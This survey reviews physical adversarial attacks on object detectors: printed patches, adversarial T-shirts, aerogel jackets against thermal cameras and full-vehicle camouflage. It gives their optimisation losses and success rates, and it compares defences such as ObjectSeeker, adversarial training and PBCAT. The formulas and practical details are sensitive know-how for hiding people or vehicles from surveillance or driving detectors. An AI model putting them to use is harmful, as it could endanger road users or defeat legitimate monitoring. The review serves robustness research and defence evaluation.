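Some of these numbers conflict with others in the paper. The text gives the untargeted result for Faster R-CNN as 0, not 2.90. The untargeted result for YOLO can't be 0.00, because the scores for the 20 classes average 3.4, and seven of them are 9.10. The class scores for the targeted attack on Faster R-CNN average 1.44, not 0.98. Accuracy clearly collapses either way, but small differences between rows mean little.

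The choice of label matters far more. Against Faster R-CNN, a "cow" patch reduced mAP to 0.38, a "bike" patch to about 25, and a "boat" patch to 33.50. Liu and colleagues concluded that the patch's location makes no difference, but they tested this with the relatively weak "bike" patch, which reduced mAP to 25.14 in a fixed position and 25.51 in random ones.

They also call the attack "black-box", meaning that it transfers. They computed a patch with full access to one detector and tested it on another, or computed it on COCO images and tested it on a detector trained on PASCAL VOC. The patches transferred surprisingly well. The patch computed on Faster R-CNN reduced YOLO's accuracy more than YOLO's own patch did. By contrast, Dense Adversary Generation perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN barely affected YOLO v3 in Chow and colleagues' comparison.

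### Pixel values outside the printable range

Lee and Kolter (2019) re-tested the patch in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* and found that Liu and colleagues had never limited its pixel values to the range from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). A detector's software can process a pixel value of 3, but no printer can produce it and no camera can record it.

Lee and Kolter write the DPatch update as

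$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha\,\nabla_\delta J\big(h_\theta(A(\delta, x, t)),\, \hat y\big)$$

and their own as

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta J(h_\theta(A(\delta, x, t)),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch, $h_\theta$ is the detector and $J$ is its training loss. DPatch lowers the loss for a false list of objects, $\hat y$, that contains only the patch. Lee and Kolter raise the loss for the real objects $y$, and they clip the patch after every step.

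In this example with invented numbers, one pixel starts at 0.8 and both versions make the same changes.

| Step | Change | Without clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | +0.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | +0.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | +0.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

A pixel value of 1.7 corresponds to about 434 on the usual scale, but an 8-bit image can't store anything above 255. The fourth step makes the clipped pixel darker, but the unclipped one would still print at full brightness, so the step would change the detector's output in the computer without changing the printed patch. Clipping at every step lets the optimisation compensate with other pixels. If the pixel were clipped only at the end, the optimisation would already have relied on the extra brightness.

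Lee and Kolter compared the two methods on YOLO v3 with COCO images, at three thresholds for the detection score.

| Patch | mAP, threshold 0.001 | mAP, threshold 0.1 | mAP, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 50.3 | 40.9 |
| DPatch, unclipped | 9.21 | 7.23 | 4.88 |
| Lee and Kolter, unclipped | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| DPatch, clipped | 39.6 | 34.7 | 26.8 |
| Lee and Kolter, clipped | 13.8 | 10.4 | 7.2 |

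With pixel values clipped to the valid range, DPatch removed less than a third of the detector's accuracy at the lowest threshold, and Lee and Kolter considered it only marginally better than a random image. However, the table's unclipped patches stayed in the top left corner at 120 by 120 pixels, while its clipped patches appeared anywhere in the image, at 80 to 120 pixels wide, with random rotations and brightness. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much clipping alone weakened DPatch.

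Lee and Kolter summarize their result as a drop in mAP from 55.4 to single digits, but the two figures use different thresholds. On the full validation set, the clipped patch's only single-digit score is 7.2, at a threshold where the baseline is 40.9.

The extreme pixel values may also explain why DPatch transferred so well. A patch several times brighter than white could disturb almost any network, whatever its weights, though neither paper tests this.

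### Why the DPatch loss is weak

Lee and Kolter suspect that DPatch has a second problem, which is that its list of true objects contains only the patch. Suppose a photograph also shows a dog, a bicycle and a car. The patch lies in one cell of YOLO's grid, and the box responsible for that cell dominates the loss, so the loss is already low once the detector recognises the patch. If the detector still reports the dog, the box-confidence part of the loss increases, but the parts for position and label do not, because they apply only to listed objects. Lee and Kolter did find that YOLO often detected the DPatch pattern with high confidence and still detected everything else.

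When the attacker instead raises the loss for the real objects, the dog, the bicycle and the car all contribute, and the loss rises most when the detector misses all three. Liu and colleagues had published almost the same objective for their untargeted attack, but they described training with the patch as the only ground-truth object. Lee and Kolter's explanation fits the results, but their method also uses the sign of the gradient, while DPatch uses the gradient itself, and they didn't test the two changes separately.

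### In front of a webcam

Lee and Kolter printed their patch on ordinary paper and placed it in view of a webcam while YOLO v3 ran on the live video. The patch made YOLO miss objects that it didn't cover, including moving ones as long as the patch was steady. They believed this was the first physical patch to do so. The patch affected distant objects less, and it had to be larger to hide them from the side of the scene. Objects that YOLO detected with enough confidence stayed visible.

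They published pictures and a video but no detection rates, and they reported no webcam test with an unoptimised sheet of the same size. They suggested that a sign on the pavement could hide pedestrians, cars and street signs from an autonomous car. The clipped patch took up 19% to 29% of the image's width, which would be hard to match on a street. A camera with a 60-degree field of view covers about 11.5 metres at a distance of 10 metres, so even the smallest patch would have to be more than 2 metres wide there.

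In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested a patch of this type more systematically, although only in one indoor scene. They pasted it into a picture at many positions and found that it stopped affecting the detection of a tennis racket once it was about 400 pixels away. The printed patch still worked when they tilted it by up to 40 degrees, but not when they turned it by more than 20 degrees in the plane of the image. It also failed in bright light when the camera overexposed the picture, which turns different bright colours into the same white and erases part of the pattern.

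### Digital tests of physical claims

Liu and colleagues computed DPatch's low mAP from impossible pixel values, so it is not evidence of how a printed patch would perform. They still called DPatch "very practical" for real-world attacks because it was small and worked anywhere in the picture.

A patch needs valid pixel values, but it also has to work when its position changes slightly. In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) optimised patches to hide every object from YOLO v3. They measured disappearances against a plain white patch in the same place, to exclude objects that the patch merely covered. A patch optimised for the centre of the image had a 95% success rate there, but only about 18% after they moved it by one pixel. Varying the position during optimisation raised the success rate across positions to 73.5%.

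When Pavlitskaya and colleagues printed these patches, no objects disappeared. They then varied colour, size and rotation during the optimisation, and the success rate was 56.1%. They present this as a real-world result, but they describe runs on COCO images, so it probably isn't a success rate for printed patches in front of a camera.

Simulating the camera more closely doesn't always make digital results match physical ones. Schack and colleagues lit their scene with a coloured lamp and trained a small network to find the digital colour change that best matched the lamp's effect. In one comparison, YOLO's mAP was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the digital copy, so the simulation made the attack look much stronger than it was. But they had only 23 training pictures, and a better model of the light might come closer.

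Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, point out that the valid range of pixel values, 0 to 1, usually includes colours that a given printer cannot produce. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to measure what their printer could produce, then restricted patches for vehicle roofs to those colours. This weakened the attack on some models and strengthened it on others. Their test with printed patches found no effect, but it was inconclusive because it could rule out only success rates above 13.3%, and the simulation had predicted 12.1%.

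The design that works best can also differ between digital and physical tests. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared a patch on a car's roof with strips on the ground around the car. In image files, the strips worked best and lowered YOLO v3's box confidence by up to 85.51%. In the physical test, the roof patch worked better, which they attribute to its more consistent visibility.

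### Why pixels outside the box matter

*Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) gives the most direct explanation of how a distant patch affects a detection. Each convolutional layer combines a position with its neighbours, so after many layers a single prediction depends on a large part of the image, and in YOLO v2 on all of it. This design makes detection fast, because the network processes the image only once, and it lets the detector use the context around an object as evidence. An attacker who places a patch elsewhere in the scene controls part of that context, which Lu and colleagues had counted among the reasons detectors should be hard to fool.

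A fall in mAP doesn't prove that a patch hides objects it doesn't touch, because false alarms at the patch also lower mAP. *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* reports patches that came to look like faces and caused false detections as well as missed faces. Lee and Kolter's patch also attracted most of YOLO's candidate boxes, so false alarms may account for part of their result.

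Saha and colleagues therefore ignored false alarms at the patch and used only images where the patch didn't overlap any object of the attacked class. For each class, they optimised one patch of 100 by 100 pixels, less than 6% of the image, in the top left corner. YOLO v2's mAP still fell from 76.85 to 56.24. In a related test with a separate patch for each image, white squares and random noise had no effect. The damage varied widely between classes, with average precision falling from 79.25 to 29.66 for aeroplanes but hardly changing for dining tables. On street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset, average precision fell from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people. All these tests were digital.

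To check the explanation, Saha and colleagues built a version of YOLO v2 whose later layers couldn't combine neighbouring positions. Its mAP was 59.55 without a patch and 59.57 with one, which is strong evidence that the patch acts through the later layers' wide view of the image. However, removing that view lowered mAP on unaltered images by 17 points.

Transformer-based detectors give a patch a more direct way to affect objects it does not touch. DETR computes a query and a key for each position in the image and compares each query with every key. For each query, a softmax converts the similarity scores into weights that add up to 1, which set how much each position contributes to the result. If four positions have equal scores of 1, each gets a weight of 0.25. If a patch raises the score of its own position to 6, that position gets a weight of 0.98 and the other three share the remaining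 0.02.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, optimised patches to draw the attention of as many queries as possible. In tests on 100 images, a corner patch covering less than 0.64% of the image lowered the mAP of one DETR model from 54.41 to 2.07. A patch of the same size that targeted only the model's output lowered it to 31.76. The effect varied by model, and a version with a smaller backbone kept an mAP of 21.03. These patches were also easier to make than Lee and Kolter's, since each had to work in only one image and one position.

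*Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling* (2024) notes that attacking a target is harder with a patch placed away from it than with one on it, because the remote patch leaves the target's own features intact. A defender can make use of those features.

### Limiting the influence of distant pixels

Saha and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of context while reducing the risk. During training, they measured how strongly each detection depended on features at every position and penalised dependence on anything outside its bounding box. The detector scored 76.09 mAP on unaltered images, almost as much as the original, and 64.84 under an attack optimised against it. The defence recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. *DetectorGuard* (2021), which introduced a defence with a provable guarantee, notes that Saha and colleagues' defence had none.

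*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) obtained stronger guarantees by hiding parts of the image. It divides the image along many horizontal and vertical lines, blanks out one side of each line in turn, and runs an ordinary detector on what remains. If a line separates the patch from an object, one of the masked images contains the object without the patch, so the attacker can't influence the detector's output on that image, whatever pattern is on the patch. A further step merges duplicate boxes without discarding all evidence of the object.

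With this defence, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee the detection of 68.0% of the objects in PASCAL VOC against any single square patch that covers 1% of the image and is well away from the object. For patches that overlap the object, they could guarantee only 22.5%. On the harder COCO images, the same detector was guaranteed to find 34.9% of objects despite distant patches. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by only about one point, but the detector has to process dozens of partly blanked copies of each frame.

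The guarantee also assumes a single patch, and it is met if a box with the right label overlaps the object by any amount. Lee and Kolter's clipped patch covered roughly 4% to 8% of the image, so the guarantees for 1% patches don't apply to it.

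## Patterns worn by people

People are harder to hide from a detector than stop signs, which are all flat octagons with the same lettering. People vary in shape, clothing and posture, and a shirt folds as its wearer moves, so an attacker can't calculate as easily where each part of a pattern will appear. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) used a printed board about 40 cm square, which a person holds in front of the body to hide from YOLO v2. Later groups put the pattern on clothes and adapted the idea to thermal cameras.

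### A board held in front of the body

ShapeShifter had pasted one picture of a sign into many scenes. Thys and colleagues instead used photographs of many different pedestrians. They ran YOLO v2 on each photograph and pasted the patch onto the middle of every person it found, after randomly changing the patch's size, brightness and contrast, adding noise and rotating it by up to 20 degrees. This needs no hand-drawn boxes, so an attacker could also use footage from the place where the camera hangs. With the detector's weights fixed, they then changed the patch to lower

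$$L = \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}} + L_{\text{obj}}$$

Here $L_{\text{obj}}$ is the highest box confidence in the image, $L_{\text{tv}}$ is the total variation, and $L_{\text{nps}}$ is a non-printability score that adds up each pixel's distance to the nearest printable colour. Thys and colleagues credit the $L_{\text{tv}}$ and $L_{\text{nps}}$ penalties to the 2016 spectacle-frame attack. They cite ShapeShifter and the stop-sign stickers as earlier attacks on detectors. The sticker attack had already minimised the highest stop-sign probability, but they don't say that they took the idea of minimising the highest score from it.

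They also tried lowering the "person" probability, alone or multiplied by the box confidence. These versions tended to make YOLO label the person as something else. One patch came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLO labelled it as one. The table shows the share of people that YOLO v2 still found in the test photographs.

| Patch | People still found |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
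| Lowers the "person" probability | 77.58% |
| Lowers the product of both | 39.31% |
| Lowers the box confidence | 26.46% |

The figure for the unaltered photographs is 100% by definition, because YOLO's own output on them served as the list of true boxes. The noise patch hid 13% of the people, so covering part of the body explains little of the effect.

All these figures come from image files. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding the printed board and judged that it worked quite well, but they published no detection rate for it. The board had to be in the right position to work, and the patches transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. The team expected that a good simulation of clothing would make it possible to print the pattern on a T-shirt.

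### Modelling the folds of a T-shirt

Six months later, Xu, Zhang and colleagues tried this in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019). They first ran the published code for the board on their own training videos and printed the result on a shirt. YOLO v2 missed the wearer in only 18% of the frames.

To measure how cloth moves, they filmed people walking in a T-shirt printed with a checkerboard. Software located up to 128 corners of the squares in each frame and matched them between frames, which showed how far the cloth had shifted at those points. A thin plate spline, a standard formula for smooth bending, filled in the rest:

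$$\Delta(p) = a_0 + a_1\phi + a_2\psi + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, U\big(\lVert \hat p_i - p\rVert\big), \qquad U(r) = r^2\log r$$

Here $\Delta(p)$ is the horizontal shift of the pixel at position $p = (\phi, \psi)$, and a second formula of the same form gives the vertical shift. The first three terms move, stretch or slant the whole pattern, and each term in the sum adds a bend centred on one checkerboard corner $\hat p_i$. Solving linear equations gives the coefficients that move each corner to where the camera recorded it.

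The optimisation applied these deformations to the pattern $\delta$ at random, along with the usual changes of size, angle and light, and minimised

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}\big[f(x'_i)\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(\delta)$$

where $x'_i$ is video frame $i$ with the deformed pattern on the shirt, and $f$ is the highest "person" score among the boxes that overlap the wearer. Xu and colleagues credit expectation over transformation to Athalye's group and total variation to the workshop paper on stop-sign stickers, so here the early sticker attack had a documented influence. They dropped the non-printability score because its weight was hard to set. Instead they printed 960 colours on a shirt, photographed them, and fitted a formula that predicts how each colour will look.

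They also measured the effect of smoothing, which Eykholt and colleagues had not reported. With less smoothing ($\lambda = 1$), the pattern succeeded in 82% of digital frames but only 51% of frames with a real shirt. With more smoothing ($\lambda = 3$), the rates were 74% and 57%. Sharper patterns work better in digital images, but they lose more detail when a camera records them.

The physical test used 24 videos with 928 frames, in which two or three people walked together and one wore the adversarial shirt. At a threshold of 0.7, both detectors found more than 97% of people in normal clothing. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded, with patterns optimised separately for each detector.

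| Pattern on the shirt | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Method designed for the board | 18% | 14% |
| New method without the cloth model | 37% | 26% |
| New method with the cloth model | 57% | 47% |

The cloth model added about 20 percentage points to the success rate in these videos. In further tests against YOLO v2 with five new people, the advantage was smaller in some busy scenes. The success rate was 73% with the cloth model and 69% without it in an office, and 54% and 51% at a crossroads. The shirt worked well up to about 4 metres away and 20 degrees off centre. The success rate fell sharply at 30 degrees, where part of the pattern was out of view, and was 32% when the wearer sat down. In digital images, shirts optimised for one detector fooled the other only 10% to 13% of the time.

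### Many detectors and a plain grey patch

In the same month, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, attacked all the strong boxes together instead of the strongest one:

$$L_{\text{obj}}(P) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, I}\sum_i \max\big\{S_i + 1,\ 0\big\}^2$$

$S_i$ is the raw score of candidate box $i$ after software has pasted patch $P$ onto the people in image $I$ with random changes $\theta$. A positive score means the detector reports a person. A box with a score of 2 adds 9 to the loss, a box at 0 adds 1, and a box at −1 or below adds nothing, so boxes that are already safely suppressed don't affect the optimisation. Wu and colleagues cite Athalye's group for averaging over random changes. They also use a small total variation penalty, but for a new reason. Shrinking the patch to fit a person leaves some of its pixels almost unused, and the penalty keeps those pixels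 similar to their neighbours.

Their controls show how much of the drop in detection comes from covering the torso. One version of Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 82.2 for people without patches and 50.0 when each person had a plain grey patch. A patch optimised on that detector reduced the score to 23.5, and one optimised on YOLO v2 reduced it to 21.5. The grey patch therefore accounts for about half of the total drop. The YOLO v2 patch transferred well to Faster R-CNN, but transfer from Faster R-CNN to YOLO was much weaker. A patch computed on another version of Faster R-CNN reduced YOLO v3's score to 57.6, compared with 65.6 for the grey patch.

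For the physical tests, Wu and colleagues photographed people holding posters at 15 locations. The controls included a white poster, part of a Seurat painting that resembles the YOLO v2 patch, and the YOLO v2 patch held upside down. The upside-down patch has the same colours and shapes as the upright one but did poorly, so the attack depends on the specific pattern. None of the printed stop-sign tests had such a control.

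Adversarial patterns hid people less reliably when printed on sweatshirts than when added to image files. Sweatshirts with patterns made to fool YOLO v2 hid the wearer from that detector in about half of the photographs and did not transfer well to other detectors. To find out why physical attacks are weaker, Wu and colleagues printed photographs of people, dressed these "paper dolls" in paper patches and photographed them again. The attack worked only slightly better on the dolls than with posters, even though the dolls involved no real cloth or bodies. They concluded that the camera causes most of the loss in effectiveness, through pixelation, compression and image processing.

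Wu's group also simulated crumpling with thin plate splines but, unlike Xu and colleagues, found that patterns optimised this way did worse, even on flat posters. Wu's group generated the crumples at random, while Xu's group took the folds from film of real shirts on moving people. Random crumples may be less realistic and harder to optimise against, which would also explain why the pattern optimised with them was weaker in image files. Each sweatshirt appeared in only 40 photographs, too few to measure a small difference. Xu's T-shirt videos are better evidence about moving cloth, but neither group tested the other's version.

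### Clothing that works from every side

A single pattern on the chest can't hide someone who turns away from the camera. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) addressed part of this problem by simulating wrinkles, the body's curvature and partly hidden patterns. It reports success against YOLO v2 in up to 100% of tests with a stationary wearer and 77% with a moving one.

In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022), Hu, Huang and colleagues covered whole garments with AdvTexture, a repeating pattern. Every local area of the pattern can fool the detector, so it doesn't matter which part faces the camera. They first trained a network to generate textures, then searched for the network input that gives the best repeating tile.

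The search uses toroidal cropping, which treats the tile as if its right edge joined its left and its top joined its bottom. If a tile is 100 pixels wide, a crop of the same width that starts at column 70 contains columns 70 to 99 followed by columns 0 to 69. A camera would record the same arrangement from cloth printed with repeated tiles. Optimising over random toroidal crops therefore keeps the attack from depending on where a tile begins.

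Zhang and colleagues describe AdvTexture as an extension of the patch method used for the board, and its optimisation is still based on patches. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) rendered the clothing on a 3D figure, and an undefended Faster R-CNN's average precision for people fell from 86.4 to 0.2. AdvCaT, a later design whose texture looks like ordinary camouflage, lowered the score to 0.3.

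### Labels, boxes and suppression together

The attacks on people so far lower the scores of boxes. TriPatch, which Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, adds two losses meant to disrupt the position of boxes and non-maximum suppression. The first part of its objective is the average "person" score. The second multiplies each box's score by its IoU with the real person. The third covers pairs of high-scoring boxes:

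$$L_3 = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\; c_i\, c_j\, \log\!\big(1 + e^{\,o_{ij} - \tau}\big)$$

The mean covers every pair among a fixed number of top-scoring boxes. The score of box $i$ is $c_i$, the IoU of boxes $i$ and $j$ is $o_{ij}$, and the suppression threshold is $\tau$, typically 0.5. Another term keeps the patch's brightness moderate and its surface smooth. Yan and colleagues cite both the board and the T-shirt as attacks on a single output.

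Yan and colleagues say the third loss makes boxes suppress each other, but minimising it pushes boxes apart, which leads suppression to delete fewer of them. The loss probably helps the attack more by lowering the boxes' scores. Moving two boxes from an IoU of 0.7 to no overlap lowers their term in the loss by about 40%, while halving both scores lowers it by 75%. Lower scores also reduce the second loss. Yan and colleagues found that removing any of the three losses weakened the attack, but this doesn't prove that the attack disrupts three separate stages.

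In digital tests, TriPatch does better than the older method. With detections on unaltered photographs counted as 100, it lowered YOLO v2's mAP to 0.89, compared with 5.66 for the older method, and Faster R-CNN's to 28.40, compared with 39.41. The transfer results are harder to interpret because the paper's text and the labels in its results table disagree about which detector each patch was computed on. A patch computed on YOLO v2 left Faster R-CNN at 44.25 according to the text, but at 1.15 according to the labels. The text is probably right, because under that reading YOLO v2 is consistently easy to fool and Faster R-CNN consistently hard.

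In the physical trial, the group tested a 24 cm square print 20 times at each combination of three distances and three angles. They report high success rates, but the greatest distance was 1.5 metres, much closer than most surveillance cameras. They compared the results with those for people who wore no patch, so the trial doesn't separate the pattern's effect from the effect of covering the body.

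### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records heat, so printed colours don't help. *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (2021) describes an early attack that used warm bulbs on a board, and cites both the printed board and the T-shirt. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), Zhu, Huang and colleagues hid the pattern inside an ordinary-looking jacket. The pattern consists of 36 squares of aerogel, each 6 cm wide. Aerogel is an insulating material, so the squares block body heat and appear black to the camera.

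The optimisation can change only the position and angle of each square. It renders the jacket on a 3D body from all sides and lowers the highest object score among boxes that overlap the person. Another term keeps the squares apart. Zhu and colleagues credit expectation over transformation for the random shifts and temperature changes they simulate. In the physical test, volunteers turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera, which gave 6,000 images. The table shows how often YOLO v9 missed the volunteers.

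| Clothing | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Squares in random positions | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Squares in optimised positions | 80.11% | 76.85% |

The random layout makes this one of the best-controlled trials on people. Insulation alone added 15 to 19 percentage points, and the arrangement of the squares added another 54. The jacket became much less effective beyond 8 metres, and crossing the arms lowered its success rate from 81% to 61%. Above 30 °C, the aerogel can be nearly as warm as the body, so the pattern fades. The jacket transferred poorly to DINO, which missed the wearer only 18.55% of the time, but a second jacket optimised on three detectors raised this to 57.29%.

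How well a fixed thermal pattern works can also depend on the background. In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) aim to make the detector's internal features for a person resemble those of the surroundings. They made foil patches for particular settings and tested them on YOLO v5. The patch designed for open country succeeded 91.18% of the time there but 31.03% in a city, where a patch designed for cities succeeded 80.43% of the time. They then built a panel of 24 cells whose heat emission changes with voltage, so the wearer can switch patterns. With the matching pattern, the panel succeeded 82.35% of the time in open country and 56.25% in the city. The abstract reports a success rate of up to 91.55% for dynamic patches, which is higher than either result for the panel.

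### Defences against clothing

Zhang and colleagues, who had shown that larger patches defeat a defence based on limiting features, later tested nine defences against a printed shirt and trousers. They optimised the texture on a 3D body against three versions of Faster R-CNN at once: an undefended one, one with the feature limit (FNC), and one with adversarial training. Adversarial training adds perturbations to the training images so that the detector learns to give correct answers despite them. The adversarially trained version came from Li, Chen and Hu's earlier work on backbones, and its training perturbations changed each pixel by at most 4 levels out of 255.

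Two people then wore the clothes and turned in front of a camera. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded, next to the results for clothes optimised only on the undefended detector.

| Defence | Clothes for the undefended detector | Clothes for three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training with small noise | 5.47% | 64.84% |
| IDBD, removes suspiciously complex regions | 25.00% | 69.53% |
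| UDF, adds a protective frame to the image | 72.66% | 81.25% |
| LGS, weakens sharp changes between pixels | 28.12% | 82.81% |
| Jedi, finds and fills in complex regions | 78.91% | 87.50% |
| APE, limits unusual features in suspect regions | 92.19% | 94.53% |
| SAC, trained to find patches | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard, trained to find patches | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| FNC, limits strong features everywhere | 95.31% | 98.44% |

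SAC and NAPGuard gave exactly the same results as no defence for every outfit, so they apparently never treated the clothing as a patch. Adversarial training almost completely stopped attacks from clothes designed for the ordinary detector, and failed only when the attacker had included the defended model in the optimisation. The rates are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each test used 128 frames. The trial included no clothes with a random print, although in simulation a random texture left the undefended detector with an average precision of 88.52.

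PBCAT extends the same adversarial training to visible patches. For about half of the objects in each training image, it places a square at a random position within the object's bounding box and divides it into 64 smaller squares. It selects the 32 smaller squares where the gradient is largest, because changes there affect the loss most, and lets their pixels change by up to 64 levels. It also adds faint noise of up to 4 levels to the whole image. Li and colleagues then computed new attacks directly on each trained detector. The table shows the average precision for people.

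| Training of Faster R-CNN | No attack | Board's patch method | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Small noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on square patches alone gave almost no protection against clothing, with a score of 1.6 on AdvTexture. Adding the faint noise raised the score to 24.9, and choosing the smaller squares by their gradient produced the rest of the gain. The benefit also depends on the detector. A transformer-based detector trained with PBCAT scored 56.8 against AdvCaT but only 16.8 against AdvTexture.

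These results don't conflict with the clothing study, which tested the small-noise training but not PBCAT. Its attack was also less constrained. Zhang and colleagues let every pixel of the clothing take any colour, while AdvTexture has to repeat and AdvCaT has to look like camouflage. The small-noise detector scored 5.97 against their attack in simulation, far below its 30.5 and 39.6 in the table. PBCAT might therefore also do worse against such clothes.

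Printing and filming usually weaken an attack, so Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough. But the best defence in simulation may not be the best in front of a camera. Jedi scored highest of the nine defences against the three-version texture in simulation, but came only fifth when people wore the clothes. The physical evidence for PBCAT is four videos of AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothing, in which the trained detector found the wearer in most frames. The makers of those clothes had not optimised them against PBCAT, which can make a large difference. In the clothing study, the success rate against small-noise training rose from 5.47% to 76.56% when the attackers designed an outfit specifically for it.

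## Vehicle camouflage designed in simulation

Lu and colleagues could fit one flat texture to all their videos by matching eight corners of a stop sign, because the sign's whole printed face is visible in every frame. This doesn't work for a car, because a picture of the bonnet taken from in front and a picture of the boot taken from behind may share no painted surface. According to *Learning Coated Adversarial Camouflages for Object Detectors* (2021), patches optimised with flat transformations therefore lose much of their effect as the viewpoint changes.

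Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, optimised a single pattern for a whole category, such as all cars, and varied it with transformations meant to imitate curved or flexible surfaces. Their attack targets the detector's proposals, labels and box positions together. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *DTA*, point out that such a pattern covers only part of the object, so it works only from certain angles. To hide a car from every side, an attacker needs a pattern for the entire surface and pictures of that pattern from every direction. Rendering produces these pictures by computing what a camera would record of a 3D model.

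### From the texture to the detector and back

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA*, covered a whole car except for its glass, tyres and lights. Their 3D model consists of a mesh $M$, which gives the car's shape, and a texture $T$, a flat image that the software wraps around the mesh. Each round starts with a street scene $B$ from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, along with the exact camera position $\theta$. The renderer $R$ draws the textured car from that position, and a mask $m$, which is 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere, pastes it into the scene:

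$$I = m\cdot R(M, T;\theta) + (1-m)\cdot B$$

YOLO v3 then processes the picture $I$, and the attacker lowers a loss $L$ with four parts: the IoU of the predicted box with the real car, the box confidence, the probability of "car", and a smoothness term that measures the differences between neighbouring pixels. Wang and colleagues credit the box-confidence term to earlier work, including the board that Thys and colleagues designed to hide people, and the smoothness term to the 2016 spectacle frames.

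The gradient returns along the same path:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial T} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\cdot m\cdot \frac{\partial R}{\partial T}$$

If a pixel shows the left door, the renderer passes its gradient to the point on the texture that coloured it. Background pixels contribute nothing, and the parts of the car that are out of view receive no gradient from that picture. The next picture may show the right door, so every part of the texture receives gradients at some point over the 12,500 training pictures.

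### Simulators that give no gradient

The factor $\partial R/\partial T$ exists only if the renderer is differentiable. Game engines draw shadows and reflections much more realistically than differentiable renderers do, but they don't compute how each pixel would change with the texture. In *CAMOU*, Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues (2019) instead used a substitute network that approximates the simulator and the detector together. As Wiyatno and colleagues describe it, the network takes the camouflage, the background and the vehicle as inputs and predicts a single detection score. The attacker renders a camouflage in the Unreal game engine, runs the real detector on the picture and trains the network on the result. The attacker then uses the network's gradient to find a camouflage with a lower predicted score, renders it and adds it to the training data. The targets were Mask R-CNN and YOLO v3,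 according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023).

The network has seen only the patterns rendered so far, so its gradient may be wrong for new ones. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) searches among mosaic patterns without using gradients, and enlarges and repeats each pattern over the car.

Suryanto and colleagues trained a network to imitate the rendering but not the detector, so that they could still use the detector's true gradient. They rendered a car in CARLA in many plain colours, and the network learned how each scene changes a colour. This includes the shadows and reflections that the scene casts on the car, which an ordinary neural renderer leaves out because it draws the car separately from the background. In an invented example, a point on the door has a red value of 200 in the texture but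 130 in the picture, and a texture value of 100 appears as 80. Both pairs fit the rule "halve the value and add 30", where the halving could come from shade and the 30 from reflected light. The network stores such adjustments for every pixel as multiplications, additions and subtractions, all of which have simple gradients.

### Results in simulation

The table gives the percentage of correct detections that Wang and colleagues report for simulated cars. They computed their texture on YOLO v3, so all four columns measure transfer. DAS is an earlier rendering attack that covers the roof, bonnet and doors. Wang and colleagues also extended it to the whole car. They took the figures for the other earlier methods from the DAS paper, which used the same test pictures.

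| Camouflage | YOLO v5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.07 | 86.04 | 81.54 | 89.24 |
| Universal Physical Camouflage | 82.41 | 76.94 | 74.58 | 81.97 |
| CAMOU | 74.01 | 69.64 | 73.81 | 76.44 |
| DAS, part of the car | 72.58 | 62.11 | 68.81 | 70.21 |
| DAS, whole car | 60.52 | 51.43 | 49.93 | 52.07 |
| FCA | 32.07 | 34.00 | 28.67 | 30.80 |

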